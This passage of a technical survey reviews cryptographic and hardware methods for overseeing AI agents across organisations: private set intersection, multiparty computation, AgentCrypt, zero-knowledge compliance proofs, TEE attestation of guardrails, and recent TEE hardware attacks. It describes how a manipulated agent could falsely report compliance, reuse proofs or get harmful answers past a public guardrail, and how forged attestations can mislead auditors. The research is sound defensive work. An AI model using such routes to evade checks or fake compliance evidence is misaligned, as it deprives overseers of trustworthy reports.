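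The 170 seconds cover only the matching. The institutions must first create their points, and Arpaci and colleagues found in a separate comparison that this had become the slower part. They give no measured figure for communication, only that it grows in proportion to the threshold, the number of institutions and the length of the longest list. The design allows an estimate, though. Each institution sends 20 tables, each with three slots for every address on the longest list, and each slot holds a 61-bit number. In an average hour this comes to at least 66 megabytes per institution, or about 2.2 gigabytes in total. A small college sends as much as a large university, because all tables must be the same size.

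The aggregator never sees an address, but it learns how many addresses reached the threshold and which institutions reported each of them. Each institution learns which of its own addresses matched, and by default the institutions also tell one another how long their lists are. These guarantees fail if the aggregator colludes with an institution that has the key. A second version spreads the key over several key holders and stays private as long as at least one of them doesn't collude with the aggregator. This version takes about ten times longer to create the points and needs five rounds of messages instead of one.

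Over-threshold PSI is therefore practical for real logs of this size, at least where an hourly result is soon enough. The 95% figure is the share of attacks that the rule catches. The rule would also reveal the address of a legitimate service that contacts three universities in an hour, and the study doesn't report how many of the revealed addresses belonged to attackers.

An investigator may also need to know who holds the matching entries, for example to trace a suspicious account through several banks. *Practical Traceable Over-Threshold Multi-Party Private Set Intersection* (Yang, You and colleagues, 2025) presents two protocols in which one party learns which of its entries are on at least a set number of lists and which other parties hold them.

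### What makes a joint check slow?

Much of the delay comes from waiting for messages. MPC protocols run in rounds, and the parties can't start a new round until they receive the messages from the last one. Messages that don't depend on one another can share a round, so 10,000 comparisons take much less than 10,000 times as long as one. Wang and colleagues compared 10,000 pairs of 32-bit numbers in 0.27 seconds on a fast local network. The same task took 6.1 seconds on a simulated long-distance connection with a delay of 100 milliseconds and less bandwidth.

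Those figures assume that the parties follow the protocol, even if they are curious about each other's data. To protect the result against parties that cheat, the protocol attaches a tag to every share, so that the others can detect any change and stop. This raised the times to 1.1 and 11.4 seconds. The tags protect only the calculation, so a party can still enter a false number at the start or refuse to finish.

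Ling and colleagues measured the effect of adding parties. In the following runs, each party had a list of about a million entries, and the protocol looked for entries that were on all the lists.

| Parties | Protected against curious parties | Protected against cheating parties |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.2 s, 231 MB | 5.1 s, 446 MB |
| 10 | 3.3 s, 626 MB | 9.0 s, 1,239 MB |
| 15 | 6.0 s, 956 MB | 13.1 s, 1,900 MB |

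Protection against cheating roughly doubles the amount of data and makes the protocol two to three times slower, a modest overhead for organisations that don't trust one another. But these times are for a fast network and exclude the preparation. On a connection with 200 megabits per second, a ten-party run took 66 seconds with the protection and 9 seconds without it. The protocol also assumes that the party that sends the final labels doesn't collude with the party that receives them.

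Protecting against collusion can make the computation far slower. The faster protocol by Yang and colleagues took 6.2 seconds for five parties with 65,536 entries each and a threshold of three, but at this threshold it is not safe if two parties collude. The other protocol took 208 seconds and stays private even if all parties but one collude. Both assume that every party follows the protocol.

Adding, comparing and matching data are therefore practical for a handful of organisations, and often finish within seconds. Running a language model under MPC to judge free text takes far more computing resources than these simple checks on structured data.

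### Keeping data private when the agent makes a mistake

An MPC protocol computes whatever function the parties have agreed on. When an AI agent decides which records to fetch and what to calculate, it may choose wrongly, or an attacker may manipulate it. Karthikeyan, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *AgentCrypt*, describe a system from the bank J.P. Morgan that is meant to keep data private even then. It relies mainly on ordinary encryption instead of MPC. Karthikeyan and colleagues first published it in December 2025 and revised its levels and security definitions in May 2026. The current version has three levels:

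- **Level 1** has no protection. Agents exchange readable data, which is suitable only for public information.
- **Level 2** allows agents to retrieve and pass on records, but only in encrypted form. The person who made the request can read a record only with the right key.
- **Level 3** also allows an agent to calculate with the records. A separate program around the agent, called the wrapper, encrypts the result before it leaves.

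Every cell in the database has a policy specifying who may read it. Level 2 uses identity-based encryption, in which a role such as "Aaron's manager" can itself serve as the public key. In one example, Alice manages an employee called Aron, and an agent is supposed to send her Aron's salary. The agent confuses the names and fetches Aaron's salary instead. The retrieval tool automatically encrypts it for Aaron's manager, so the task fails but Alice can't read Aaron's salary.

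The same applies to agents that just pass data along. If a lender's agent requests a credit score through three intermediaries, all three handle only the encrypted score.

At Level 3, a computed result inherits the policies of all the data that went into it, so only someone who may read every input may read the result. This can prevent indirect leaks. Suppose Alice may see her own salary and Bob's, but not Charlie's. She asks for her own salary if Charlie earns more than 100,000, and for Bob's otherwise. She may read either salary, but which one she receives would tell her whether Charlie earns more than 100,000. Because the answer depends on Charlie's salary, the rule stops her from reading it.

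This rule would be too strict for the three firms with the joint spending limit. Whether they are over the limit depends on all three figures, and no firm may read all three, so no firm could read the answer. For such cases, Karthikeyan and colleagues allow approved tools that compute one specific function, such as an average, and give the result its own policy. Someone must therefore decide in advance which joint answers are safe to release.

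The language model has no control over the encryption, so privacy doesn't depend on the agent's reasoning. The security proof assumes an attacker could choose everything the model writes. The wrapper tracks what the agent has read and applies the policies by fixed rules, whatever reasons the agent gives. Convincing the agent that it is a system administrator doesn't give the agent an administrator's key.

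Karthikeyan and colleagues report that agents reasoned correctly in at least 84% of 914 scenarios, and that the data stayed private in all of them. They modelled the scenarios on American and European privacy rules, generated them with GPT-4o and had people check them. Agents handled nearly all impersonation attempts correctly, but when data had to pass along a chain of five agents, it reached the right recipient in only 48% of the scenarios. The agents did not act correctly in any of the 12 scenarios based on real data thefts.

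The 84% is a weighted average that appears to count the same 144 ordinary scenarios four times, once for each type of error. In the remaining 338 scenarios, which cover attacks and longer interactions, the published rates average about 63%. If every scenario counted once, the overall figure would be roughly 70%. This strengthens the case for protection outside the model, because the agents erred more often than the headline figure suggests.

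The 100% privacy result mainly confirms that the wrapper worked as designed, and it applies only to data with a correct policy. When Karthikeyan and colleagues removed the policies from some cells and sent 120 queries about those cells, the system stopped every time without returning data. A wrong policy is more dangerous than a missing one, because the system enforces it just as it would a correct one.

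The standard version of Level 3 has a further limitation for separate organisations, because the agent that does the calculation reads the raw data, and whoever runs the agent can therefore access all of it. Karthikeyan and colleagues offer fully homomorphic encryption, which allows any calculation on encrypted data, as an option for records that the agent must not see. Sorting 50 numbers this way took about 150 seconds.

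## Can an organisation prove that its agent complied without showing the records?

Some checks don't need a joint computation, because a single organisation or department holds the decisive figure. If it only reports that its agent kept to the policy, the checker has to trust the report, and an attacker who has manipulated the agent can make the agent falsely report compliance. A zero-knowledge proof lets the checker verify the claim without seeing the figure.

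### How can a proof convince without revealing anything?

Completeness and soundness make a proof convincing. The proof is also zero-knowledge if someone who doesn't know the secret could produce a perfect imitation of the whole exchange. The checker then learns nothing from the exchange, because it could have produced the same thing without the secret.

Gopalakrishna gives a small example of Schnorr's protocol, in which a prover shows that it knows a secret number. The secret is 7, and the public value is 2⁷ modulo 23, which is 13. With numbers this small, anyone could find the secret by trial and error, but with numbers of more than 600 digits, nobody knows how to find it in a reasonable time.

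1. The prover picks a random number, say 3, and sends 2³ = 8.
2. The checker replies with a random challenge, say 5.
3. The prover multiplies the challenge by the secret and adds its random number: 5 × 7 + 3 = 38. Powers of 2 modulo 23 repeat every 11 steps, so it only needs to send the remainder of 38 divided by 11, which is 5.
4. The checker tests whether 2⁵ equals 8 × 13⁵ modulo 23. Both are 9, so it accepts.

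The random number hides the secret in the prover's answer. A prover who doesn't know the secret can pass only by guessing the challenge before sending the first message, which works one time in 11 here and practically never with large numbers. The protocol is zero-knowledge because anyone, even without the secret, can pick the challenge and answer first and then work out a first message that fits, and the result looks exactly like a real exchange.

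Most practical systems do without a live challenge. Instead, the prover calculates the challenge by putting the statement and its own first message through a hash function, which turns any data into a short, unpredictable code. The prover therefore can't choose a convenient challenge, and the proof is a file that anyone can check later.

### Proving that an order is within the limit

Gopalakrishna's gateway, published in August 2026, applies such proofs to the trading firm's problem. An agent tries to place a $7.35 million order for a client whose limit is $10 million, and a risk agent has to confirm that the order is within the limit. The gateway, a small program without a language model, stands between the two agents.

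1. The gateway issues a request that names the predicate, the order and both agents, and contains a number that it will accept only once.
2. A program located next to the trading data reads the amount, *v*, and seals it in a commitment *C* = *vG* + *rH*. *G* and *H* are fixed public points on an elliptic curve, and *r* is a random number that hides *v*.
3. The gateway calculates limit × *G* − *C*. This is a commitment to the limit minus the amount, here $2.65 million, although the gateway knows neither the amount nor the difference.
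4. The program next to the data proves that both sealed numbers, counted in cents, are between 0 and 2³² − 1 (about 4.3 billion).
5. The gateway verifies the proof, adds an entry to its log and tells the risk agent that the order may go ahead.

The range matters because the arithmetic wraps around, as on a clock, so a negative number appears as a very large positive one. For an order of $12.5 million, the difference would be minus $2.5 million, which becomes a number with more than 70 digits, far outside the range. The amount also needs a range proof, because otherwise a cheating prover could commit to minus $5 million, and the difference of $15 million would pass.

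Gopalakrishna built two versions of the range proof. The simpler one seals each of a number's 32 binary digits separately and proves that each is either 0 or 1 without revealing which. The digits, weighted by 1, 2, 4 and so on, must add up to the number in the commitment, so that number can't be negative or too large to write with 32 binary digits. The version for practical use uses a method called Bulletproofs, which shrinks the proof from 28.3 kilobytes to 608 bytes.

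The risk agent learns only that the predicate holds, though anyone watching the traffic can still see how often such checks happen. The log contains the commitment and a fingerprint of the proof, but no amounts, so it doesn't become a second store of confidential data. Each entry also includes a fingerprint of the previous one, which makes later changes detectable.

### Who sets the limit, and what stops an agent reusing a proof?

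A proof is only as strict as the predicate it refers to. If agents could define their own predicates, a manipulated agent could register a limit high enough to allow any order and then correctly prove that it had complied. In Gopalakrishna's design, the team that owns the policy signs each predicate, and the gateway checks the signature every time it reads the predicate.

An agent could also try to attach the proof for a small order to a large one. To prevent this, the prover includes all the request's details in the data used to calculate the challenge, so the proof fails for any other order, agent or version of the policy. *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández, 2026) defines these ties formally and explains what goes wrong without each one. For instance, if the proof doesn't name the agent, another agent can use it,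 and if it doesn't name the policy version, it can pass under rules that no longer apply. The gateway also has to keep a record of the requests it has accepted, since the mathematics doesn't stop anyone from submitting the same proof twice.

None of this helps if the agent can place the order by another route, so the trading system must refuse every order covered by the policy that arrives without a valid proof. Two common standards, the Model Context Protocol (MCP) for connecting agents to tools and Agent2Agent for connecting agents to each other, have no field for a proof, so Gopalakrishna added one to both.

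Even then, a valid proof doesn't show that the system then executes the order the gateway approved. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández regard this as an open problem, because the proof is complete before the action begins. Closing the gap would take separate evidence from the system that executes the order, such as a signed receipt or an attestation. Circumstances can also change between the check and the action. For example, a client's limit may fall.

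In eleven adversarial experiments, Gopalakrishna's gateway rejected altered proofs, proofs reused for another request or policy version, and predicates without a valid signature. It also detected a changed log entry, and none of 2,000 random forgery attempts succeeded. Another 19 checks tested the system over MCP and Agent2Agent, where it refused orders with a missing, altered or reused proof. These tests mainly show that the software works as designed. As Gopalakrishna acknowledges, the claim that nobody can forge a proof rests on established mathematics.

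Gopalakrishna mainly considers a single enterprise with internal boundaries, such as between a trading desk and a risk department, and assumes that the gateway and the keys for signing predicates are secure. The same proofs would work between companies, but they would first have to agree on who runs the gateway, who signs the predicates and how to recognise one another's agents. Management can settle these questions within a single enterprise.

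### Measured and simulated systems

On one virtual processor core, a 608-byte Bulletproofs range proof took 6.2 milliseconds to produce and 1.0 to verify. That proof covers one 32-bit range statement, but the limit requires two. A combined proof would cover 64 bits, and Gopalakrishna's results for a single 64-bit statement suggest it would take about 11.5 milliseconds to produce and 1.8 to verify, and would be about 672 bytes. That is still fast enough to check every order. The only measured time for the whole process, from looking up the predicate to writing the log entry, is about 1.5 seconds, and it comes from the slower version.

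Gopalakrishna compares the gateway with similar systems and points out that some of their published timings do not come from running code. *The Aegis Protocol* (Adapala and Alugubelly, 2025) had already proposed that agents prove compliance with a policy, and it reports a median proving time of 2.79 seconds. Adapala and Alugubelly tried to integrate real cryptographic software but ran into technical problems, so they simulated 1,000 agents and drew the proving times from a distribution that they had set to have this median. The 2.79 seconds is therefore an assumption based on published benchmarks. They also report that none of 20,000 simulated attacks succeeded, but the attackers never changed their strategy and the simulation involved no actual proofs.

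| System | What the proof shows | Time to prove | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopalakrishna | A sealed number is within a range | 6.2 ms | Measured |
| Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández | An agent's sealed plan satisfies a policy | 352 ms | Measured, including program start-up |
| Adapala and Alugubelly | An action complies with a policy | 2.79 s | Simulated |

The measured times can't be used to rank the systems because they prove different things and ran on different computers. The prototype by Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández took another 309 milliseconds for verification, but both of its times include starting the software from the command line.

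In another working system, described in *Zero-Knowledge Audit for Internet of Agents* (Jing and Qi, 2025), agents exchange ordinary, readable messages and afterwards prove facts about them to an outside auditor, who doesn't see the messages. According to Gopalakrishna, these facts include the format of the messages and the number of tokens (the units in which language models process text), which is useful for checking a bill. This suits two companies that already share data and want to keep it from the auditor. It wouldn't help the trading desk, which wants to keep the amount from the risk agent, because the agents see everything they send each other.

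### Proving that a decision came from the approved model

A checker may also want to know how an organisation reached a decision. Suppose a regulator has approved a bank's model for scoring credit risk, and an auditor wants to confirm that the bank's scores come from this model. The bank doesn't want to reveal the model, which is a trade secret. Scaramuzza, Cordeiro Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, developed a framework for such audits called ZKMLOps. The auditor receives

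- the proof,
- a verification key, which is needed to check it,
- a commitment to the model, which changes if anyone alters the model, and
- a Merkle root, a short fingerprint of the whole list of approved inputs that lets the bank prove that an input is on the list.

Scaramuzza and colleagues tested the framework on models of very different sizes, using an Apple workstation with 48 gigabytes of memory.

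| Model | Parameters | Time to prove one result |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on income data | 110 | 0.41 or 0.61 s, depending on the proof software |
| Small neural network for credit risk | 7,800 | 0.74 s |
| Five versions of MobileNet-v2, an image classifier | 0.4 to 3.5 million | 7.7 to 7.9 s |

Verification took between 0.15 and 0.33 seconds for the two small models. Proving time barely changes across the five image classifiers, even though the largest needs about 30 times as many multiplications as the smallest. Scaramuzza and colleagues attribute this to the software padding all five calculations to the same size. They also ran each version only once, so the figures are a poor guide to how proving time grows with model size. Large language models have thousands of times as many parameters, and proving their outputs takes far more computation.

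Even for the smallest model, proving a result took roughly 100,000 times as long as calculating it. Scaramuzza and colleagues therefore recommend full proofs for audits on demand, when an auditor asks about one particular result. A delay of a few seconds hardly matters then, and the auditor can check the proof months later without trusting a hardware maker or taking part in a joint computation. For a continuous stream of decisions, they suggest proving only a random sample. Proving one result in ten reduced the average time per result for logistic regression to 59 milliseconds, but left the auditor without proof of the other nine.

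The proof covers the model that the bank committed to, which may not be the one its customers deal with. Scaramuzza and colleagues recall the Volkswagen emissions scandal of 2015, in which software behaved differently during official tests than on the road. A bank could likewise commit to the approved model and run another one in production. In the credit example, the approved inputs are a test set validated by the regulator, so the proof also doesn't cover the scores given to actual customers. Finally, the proof software rounds the model's numbers, which can cause an error of up to about 0.1% and might change the result in a borderline case.

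### Which rules can become proofs?

Thresholds, membership of a list and logical combinations of these all translate readily into arithmetic. Gabbay (2026), in *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*, describes a translation that turns each condition into a number, which is 0 if the condition holds and positive if it doesn't:

- "*a* equals *b*" becomes (*a* − *b*)².
- "Both conditions hold" becomes the sum of their numbers, which is 0 only if both are 0.
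- "At least one condition holds" becomes the product, which is 0 if either is 0.
- A range check gives 0 if the value is within the range and 1 if it isn't.

Suppose a policy allows orders only for clients 12, 17 and 30. For client *c*, the rule becomes (*c* − 12)² × (*c* − 17)² × (*c* − 30)². This is 0 for client 17 and 5,184 for client 18. The combined rule adds the result of the range check on the amount, and the agent proves that the total is 0 without revealing the client or the amount.

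The question "Is this message suitable for the client?" can't be translated in this way, because no fixed calculation gives the answer. Gopalakrishna's gateway can record what a person or a language model decided about the message, but it can't prove that the decision was right. Many rules contain both types of question. Rhodes (2026), in *Not Self-Decidable*, gives the example of a firm that must disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days. Comparing two dates shows whether the firm met the deadline, but deciding whether a conflict was "material" requires judgement.

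Rhodes's data give a rough estimate of how common each type is. He used a language model to break rules into separate conditions. A fixed procedure could settle 153 of the 231 conditions from the EU's AI Act and guidance by FINRA, which oversees US brokers, and 49 of the 73 from the rules of a deployed credit agent, or about two thirds in each case. A language model also supplied the reference labels for the legal texts, so the share for those texts is uncertain. The share of whole rules that could become proofs must be lower, because a single condition that needs judgement rules out a complete proof.

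It is also risky to let a language model decide which conditions a fixed procedure can check. Rhodes had four models sort the 231 legal conditions. GPT-4o classified 41 as checkable, and Llama 3.1 classified 145. But on the credit agent's rules, GPT-4o labelled 71% of the conditions that needed judgement as checkable. These are older models, but a more recent reasoning model made the same mistake in 92% of cases. When a condition is mislabelled this way, the system certifies compliance that nobody has assessed.

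Some conditions look checkable but rely on data the agent itself writes. For example, one of the credit agent's rules forbids it to set a field called "customer_consent_logged" to true without the customer's explicit consent. A program can read the field, but a proof about its value would show only what the agent wrote. Rhodes built a filter that accepts a condition only if the check relies on data the agent can't write and gives the same result when the record is reworded. It accepted 20 of the 73 conditions, and 3 of those still needed judgement.

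A suitable policy can also be mistranslated into a formal rule. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) had a language model turn the written policies of a simulated airline and a simulated shop into fixed rules for blocking an agent's actions. Structural defects appeared in 36.7% of the proposed rules for the airline and 13.2% of those for the shop. For example, "authenticate the user before any action" became a rule that also blocked the tools for authenticating users, so the agent could never start. Simple automatic checks found such defects, but a rule can run without problems and still be too lenient. Gabbay stresses that a proof shows only that an action satisfies the formal rule. Someone still has to make sure that the rule matches what the policy was meant to prevent.

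## Can sealed hardware act as a checker that sees everything but tells no one?

A zero-knowledge proof needs a rule that arithmetic can express, and multiparty computation slows down sharply when a check goes beyond sums and comparisons. A trusted execution environment (TEE) avoids both problems by running ordinary programs, so a checker inside it can read free text and apply almost any rule to the original records. But the participants have to send their records to the TEE and rely on its hardware to keep everyone else out.

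### How does an outsider know which program is running?

Nobody can look inside a TEE, so outsiders depend on attestation. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, describe how it works when the program is public but some of its data are secret:

1. The developer publishes the program's source code.
2. When the TEE loads the program, the hardware calculates a hash of it, known as the measurement.
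3. The program takes an input and any secret data, and produces an output.
4. The program calculates a hash of the input and output and passes it to the hardware.
5. The hardware signs a document containing both hashes, using a key that is never supposed to leave it.
6. An outsider calculates the measurement of the public program and compares it with the one in the document. The outsider also hashes the input and output, compares the result with the second hash, and checks the signature against the hardware vendor's certificate.

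Changing a single line of the program changes the measurement, and changing the output makes the second hash wrong. The secret data don't appear in the document.

This procedure shows only afterwards that the right program ran, but a company needs to know which program will run before it sends in confidential records. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) therefore begins with a separate attestation. The TEE creates a new pair of keys, and the hardware signs the public key together with the measurement. Each party checks the signed document and then encrypts its data so that only the attested program can read it.

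### Proving that a guardrail ran

People who use somebody else's agent online usually have only the developer's word that it has any safety checks. Jin and colleagues wanted developers to be able to prove that they run a guardrail, a program that checks an agent's inputs, answers or tool calls and blocks those that break its rules. The guardrail is public, but the agent's instructions may be a trade secret. A wrapper program therefore contains the guardrail and controls everything that enters or leaves the agent. The hardware measures the wrapper before the developer loads the private agent into it. Users can then verify which guardrail checked an answer without seeing the agent's instructions.

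Jin and colleagues tested this with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can use tools and answer messages on its developer's behalf. They ran it in Nitro Enclaves, Amazon Web Services' TEE. People chatting with the agent on Telegram could ask it for an attestation. One guardrail, Llama Guard 3, classified messages as safe or unsafe. Another, Loki, checked factual claims by searching the web.

| Task | In the TEE | Without a TEE | Added time |
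|---|---|---|---|
| Safety check with Llama Guard 3 | 0.55 s | 0.42 s | 30% |
| Writing answers to the same messages | 2.83 s | 2.05 s | 38% |
| Fact check with Loki | 20.4 s | 16.0 s | 28% |
| Writing answers to factual questions | 2.41 s | 1.93 s | 25% |

Jin and colleagues report an average delay of 34%, which matches the average of the first two rows, but the average across all four rows is 30%. Response times varied widely, so both figures are rough. Producing an attestation took another 98 milliseconds and verifying it took 5 milliseconds, which hardly matters in a chat.

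The cost increased much more. The machine with the enclave cost $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times as much as the small machine that would otherwise have been enough for OpenClaw, mainly because everything in the enclave, including its operating system, has to fit in memory. That is about $140 a month instead of $8, which would deter few companies.

Verification detected every change that Jin and colleagues made to the guardrail's code, the attestation or the answer. But they warn against presenting the attestation as proof of safety. Llama Guard 3 missed 46% of the unsafe examples, and 41% of its alarms were false (an F1 score of 0.56). A dishonest developer can also study the public guardrail and design an agent that gets harmful answers past it, and a flaw in the wrapper might let the agent bypass the guardrail.

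In the experiment, the agent's model (GPT-5.1) and Llama Guard 3 both ran on outside services, so text left the enclave each time the program inside called them over the internet. The attestation shows that the program called a particular service, but not which model that service ran. Jin and colleagues leave it to users to decide whether to trust these services. They also assume that the developer may read the conversations, so their system keeps the agent's design private but not the data it handles.

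### Auditing a model that the auditor may not see

Schnabl and colleagues use a TEE to keep data private as well. In their setting, a company won't hand over its model, and an auditor won't reveal the test questions because the company could train the model to pass them. Both send their material to the TEE in encrypted form. A program inside the TEE runs the test and releases only an overall score. The hardware then signs a document that ties the score to hashes of the model, the test program and the questions, and this document goes into a public log.

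Customers can then use the model in another TEE, which compares the model's hash with the one in the log and does not start if they differ. Each answer comes with an attestation that links it to the audited model and its score. In the zero-knowledge audits by Scaramuzza and colleagues, a bank could commit to the approved model and run a different one in production. The attestations close this gap, but only for customers who check them.

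The prototype ran a compressed version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters in Nitro Enclaves.

| Set-up | Price per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second | Accuracy on a knowledge test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 processor cores | $5.80 | 1.84 | 51.4% |
| 4 processor cores without an enclave | $2.61 | 2.04 | 52.6% |
| Graphics processor, uncompressed model | $0.12 | 202 | 58.9% |

Sealing the model in an enclave slowed it by only 10% but more than doubled the price, because the enclave needed a larger machine. Running without a graphics processor (GPU), which Nitro Enclaves could not use, raised the cost far more. Schnabl and colleagues report a cost 21.7 times that of a GPU, but that figure is for the set-up without an enclave. By their prices, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. A 200-token answer would take almost two minutes in the enclave and one second on the GPU.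 That may be acceptable for an occasional audit with a few hundred questions, but not for a service with many customers, which would need GPUs with their own TEE protection.

### Several agents behind one barrier

Both systems handle one agent or model at a time. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) presents Omega, which seals many agents together and supervises the traffic between them. Omega runs on AMD processors with SEV-SNP, which protects a whole virtual machine (a simulated computer that shares a physical server with others), and on Nvidia H100 GPUs with similar protection.

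In the example used to explain Omega, a company has two agents. One analyses confidential employee data for compliance, and the other finds documents for the first. The agents depend on a language model from one supplier, an add-on that the company trained itself, and outside services such as fraud scoring. Omega hides the agents' data and the model from the cloud operator and isolates the agents from one another. A supervising program, which the agents can't alter, checks every tool call and message against a policy before letting it through.

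Omega also makes agents' actions traceable. It combines the hashes of an agent's program, model and add-ons into a single identity. A tamper-evident log then links each output to this identity, the input and the policy that applied. If something goes wrong, an auditor can find out which supplier's components were involved.

Giving each agent its own protected virtual machine would be simpler but slow. According to Bodea and colleagues, such a machine takes about 18 seconds to start, and an AMD server can run only around 500 of them. In their simulation of 10,000 agents handling a million requests in 12 hours, one request in a hundred waited more than 38 seconds to start when each agent had its own machine. Omega puts the agents in one virtual machine and measures the shared software only once. It performs about as well as a system without TEE protection, and messages between agents travel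 more than ten times faster than between separate machines.

In Omega, one supervising program handles messages from all the agents. This matters for overseeing several organisations because no local checker can see all those messages. But the organisations would first have to move their agents onto a common platform and agree on its policies. Omega also relies on components behaving properly once it has measured and approved them. A hash identifies a model reliably, but it doesn't show whether the model gives good advice or follows instructions hidden in a document.

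### A standard record for agents on different platforms

Organisations that keep their agents on separate platforms could instead exchange evidence about the agents in a common format. In August 2026, the Linux Foundation (2026), which manages many open-source projects, announced that it was taking over one such format, TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence). The software company OPAQUE had developed TRACE with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute.

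A TRACE record is a signed file about an agent's work. The example in PyPI's *TRACE v0.1*, the project's entry in the public index of Python software, includes

- the model's name and version, with a hash of its parameters,
- the type of TEE and the measurement of the program in it,
- the policy's version and hash, and whether the system was set to enforce it,
- a label for the data, here "confidential", and
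- the number of tool calls, with a hash of the full list.

Because the record contains hashes in place of the policy and the tool calls, a company can show it to others without revealing either. An auditor who has only the record can see that the agent made three tool calls under version 1.2.0 of some policy, but not what the calls were or what the policy allowed. To find out, the auditor has to obtain the originals, and can then use the hashes to confirm that nobody has changed them. TRACE therefore makes a later disclosure more credible but doesn't replace it. OPAQUE's chief executive, Aaron Fulkerson, goes further in Infosecurity Magazine's *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence* (2026), promising that widespread use of TRACE will make it possible to limit agents' actions and to "prove what they actually did".

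A set of correct records could also hide a context-fragmented violation. In the Titan case, the marketing agent's record would show an approved model, an enforced policy and the permitted tool call that sent the e-mail. Software that enforces policies may also miss such violations. Microsoft acknowledges in its documentation that its Agent Governance Toolkit doesn't connect actions that are allowed individually but harmful together. For example, an agent that may both read a database and post messages can publish the customer list.

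TRACE is still a preview whose details may change, and its management is not fully settled. The Linux Foundation's announcement named the Coalition for Secure AI as host of the technical work, but Infosecurity Magazine later learned that the foundation and OPAQUE had removed every mention of the coalition from their statements.

### Whom do the participants still have to trust?

An attestation is only as trustworthy as whoever controls the signing key. For most TEEs, that is the chip maker. For Nitro Enclaves, it is AWS, which also operates the machines, so AWS vouches for an enclave that is supposed to shut AWS out. Jin and colleagues accept this because developers who use AWS already rely on AWS, but a regulator or a competing firm may not accept it.

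The participants also have to trust the measured program. A matching hash means that the TEE runs the published code, but somebody has to read that code and check that it releases only the verdict. Jin and colleagues expect most users to leave this to a community of experts. If someone finds a flaw, participants can use the measurement to reject the affected version. The measurement doesn't help against false records, because the program processes them the same way as true ones.

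A participant may receive a genuine attestation from a sound program and still send its data to the wrong machine. A team led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden examined the protocol that combines attestation with an encrypted internet connection. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that an attacker can redirect the connection so that a client verifies a legitimate server but sends its data to a compromised one. The team tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented the attack. The flaw affects products in use, including the system Meta uses to process WhatsApp messages privately.

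### What did researchers break in 2025 and 2026?

Since the autumn of 2025, researchers have repeatedly broken the hardware protection, first with attacks that require physical access to the server. Battering RAM affected Intel's SGX and AMD's SEV-SNP on servers with DDR4, an older type of memory, according to The Hacker News (2025). It let an attacker corrupt encrypted memory or replace it with old contents. In October 2025, researchers from Purdue University and Georgia Tech followed with TEE.fail, which affects servers with the newer DDR5 memory. SecurityWeek reports that it can extract secret keys from SEV-SNP and from TDX, Intel's technology for protecting virtual machines. These include keys for signing attestations, which also let an attacker run AI programs without Nvidia's GPU protection while appearing to use it.

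*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes the most recent physical attack, disclosed in September. The attacker needs control of the server's software and one brief visit to the machine. The parts cost $159, excluding research and labour. In Intel TDX's default mode, the attacker can read a protected virtual machine's memory. Even in a stricter optional mode, the attacker can make a malicious virtual machine pass attestation as a trusted one.

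The chip makers have mostly declined to fix such problems. AMD responded to TEE.fail in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), announcing that it planned no mitigation because SEV-SNP was not designed to resist physical attacks. SC Media reports that Intel does not intend to issue one either. But according to AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, the company did provide firmware updates against another physical attack as an additional precaution, although it considered that attack out of scope too.

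Other attacks need no physical access, only control of the server's software, and a cloud operator has that by definition. All of the following concern AMD:

- **StackWarp** (January 2026) threatens the integrity of protected virtual machines on five generations of processors, according to CISPA's *StackWarp* (2026), a release from the German research centre that found it. SecurityWeek quotes the researchers' warning that attackers could steal passwords and gain lasting control of a machine. AMD rated the flaw as low severity and provided patches.
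- **Fabricked** (April 2026) lets a malicious host read and change protected memory and forge attestations. Tom's Hardware reports a success rate of 100%.
- **Mior** (November 2026) has the same consequences, and its discoverers at ETH Zurich read and changed protected memory in all 1,000 attempts. They tested only one processor, and the attack also requires control of the firmware that starts the server.
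- **Skyfall** (November 2026) lets a host read data from a protected virtual machine. In a test, the researchers recovered the key to an encrypted disk.

AMD treats attacks of this kind as its responsibility, but fixes take time to arrive. According to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), AMD lists fixes for Mior and Skyfall dated August 2026 but planned to supply server makers with the necessary firmware only in November for Skyfall and December for Mior. Customers then have to get the update from their server maker. For Omega, Bodea and colleagues exclude physical attacks but assume that the attacker controls the cloud's software, which is the situation in which Fabricked and Mior work. Omega's guarantees therefore depend on servers with up-to-date firmware.

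Side channels are harder to patch. These are signals, such as memory access patterns, that a host can observe from outside and use to infer what a program is doing. *TDXRay* (2026), a study of such signals on Intel's TDX, notes that most deployments exclude them from the threats they consider, which leaves the problem to application developers. AMD's bulletin on *TDXRay* classes the techniques as known and out of scope, and recommends programming practices that limit what a host can observe, such as making running time independent of secret data.

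These results all come from researchers' tests, and none shows such an attack being used against a working service. But the exclusion of physical attacks is a bigger problem for oversight than for ordinary cloud computing. A cloud customer wants protection from the provider, while an auditor needs it from the organisation under audit, which may own the server. If a bank runs the sealed checker in its own data centre, its staff have the physical access that AMD and Intel exclude. They could run their own program and show the auditor a forged attestation for the approved one, whereas forging a zero-knowledge proof would take a mathematical breakthrough.

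Moving the checker to an independent cloud provider removes the bank's access but not the provider's. De Meulemeester and colleagues say an attacker might reach a server through technicians, tampering during delivery or government orders, among other ways. KU Leuven (2025) notes that the Battering RAM attack leaves no trace. If the checker holds records from several organisations, one successful attack exposes all of them, just as an attack on a pooled log would.

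Schnabl and colleagues suggest running an audit separately on TEEs from different vendors, so that each participant can choose which attestation to believe. This makes it harder to pass off a false result as genuine. But each TEE needs its own copy of the model and the test questions, so a security failure in any one of them is enough to leak both.

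## What does it cost when the check needs an AI model's judgement?

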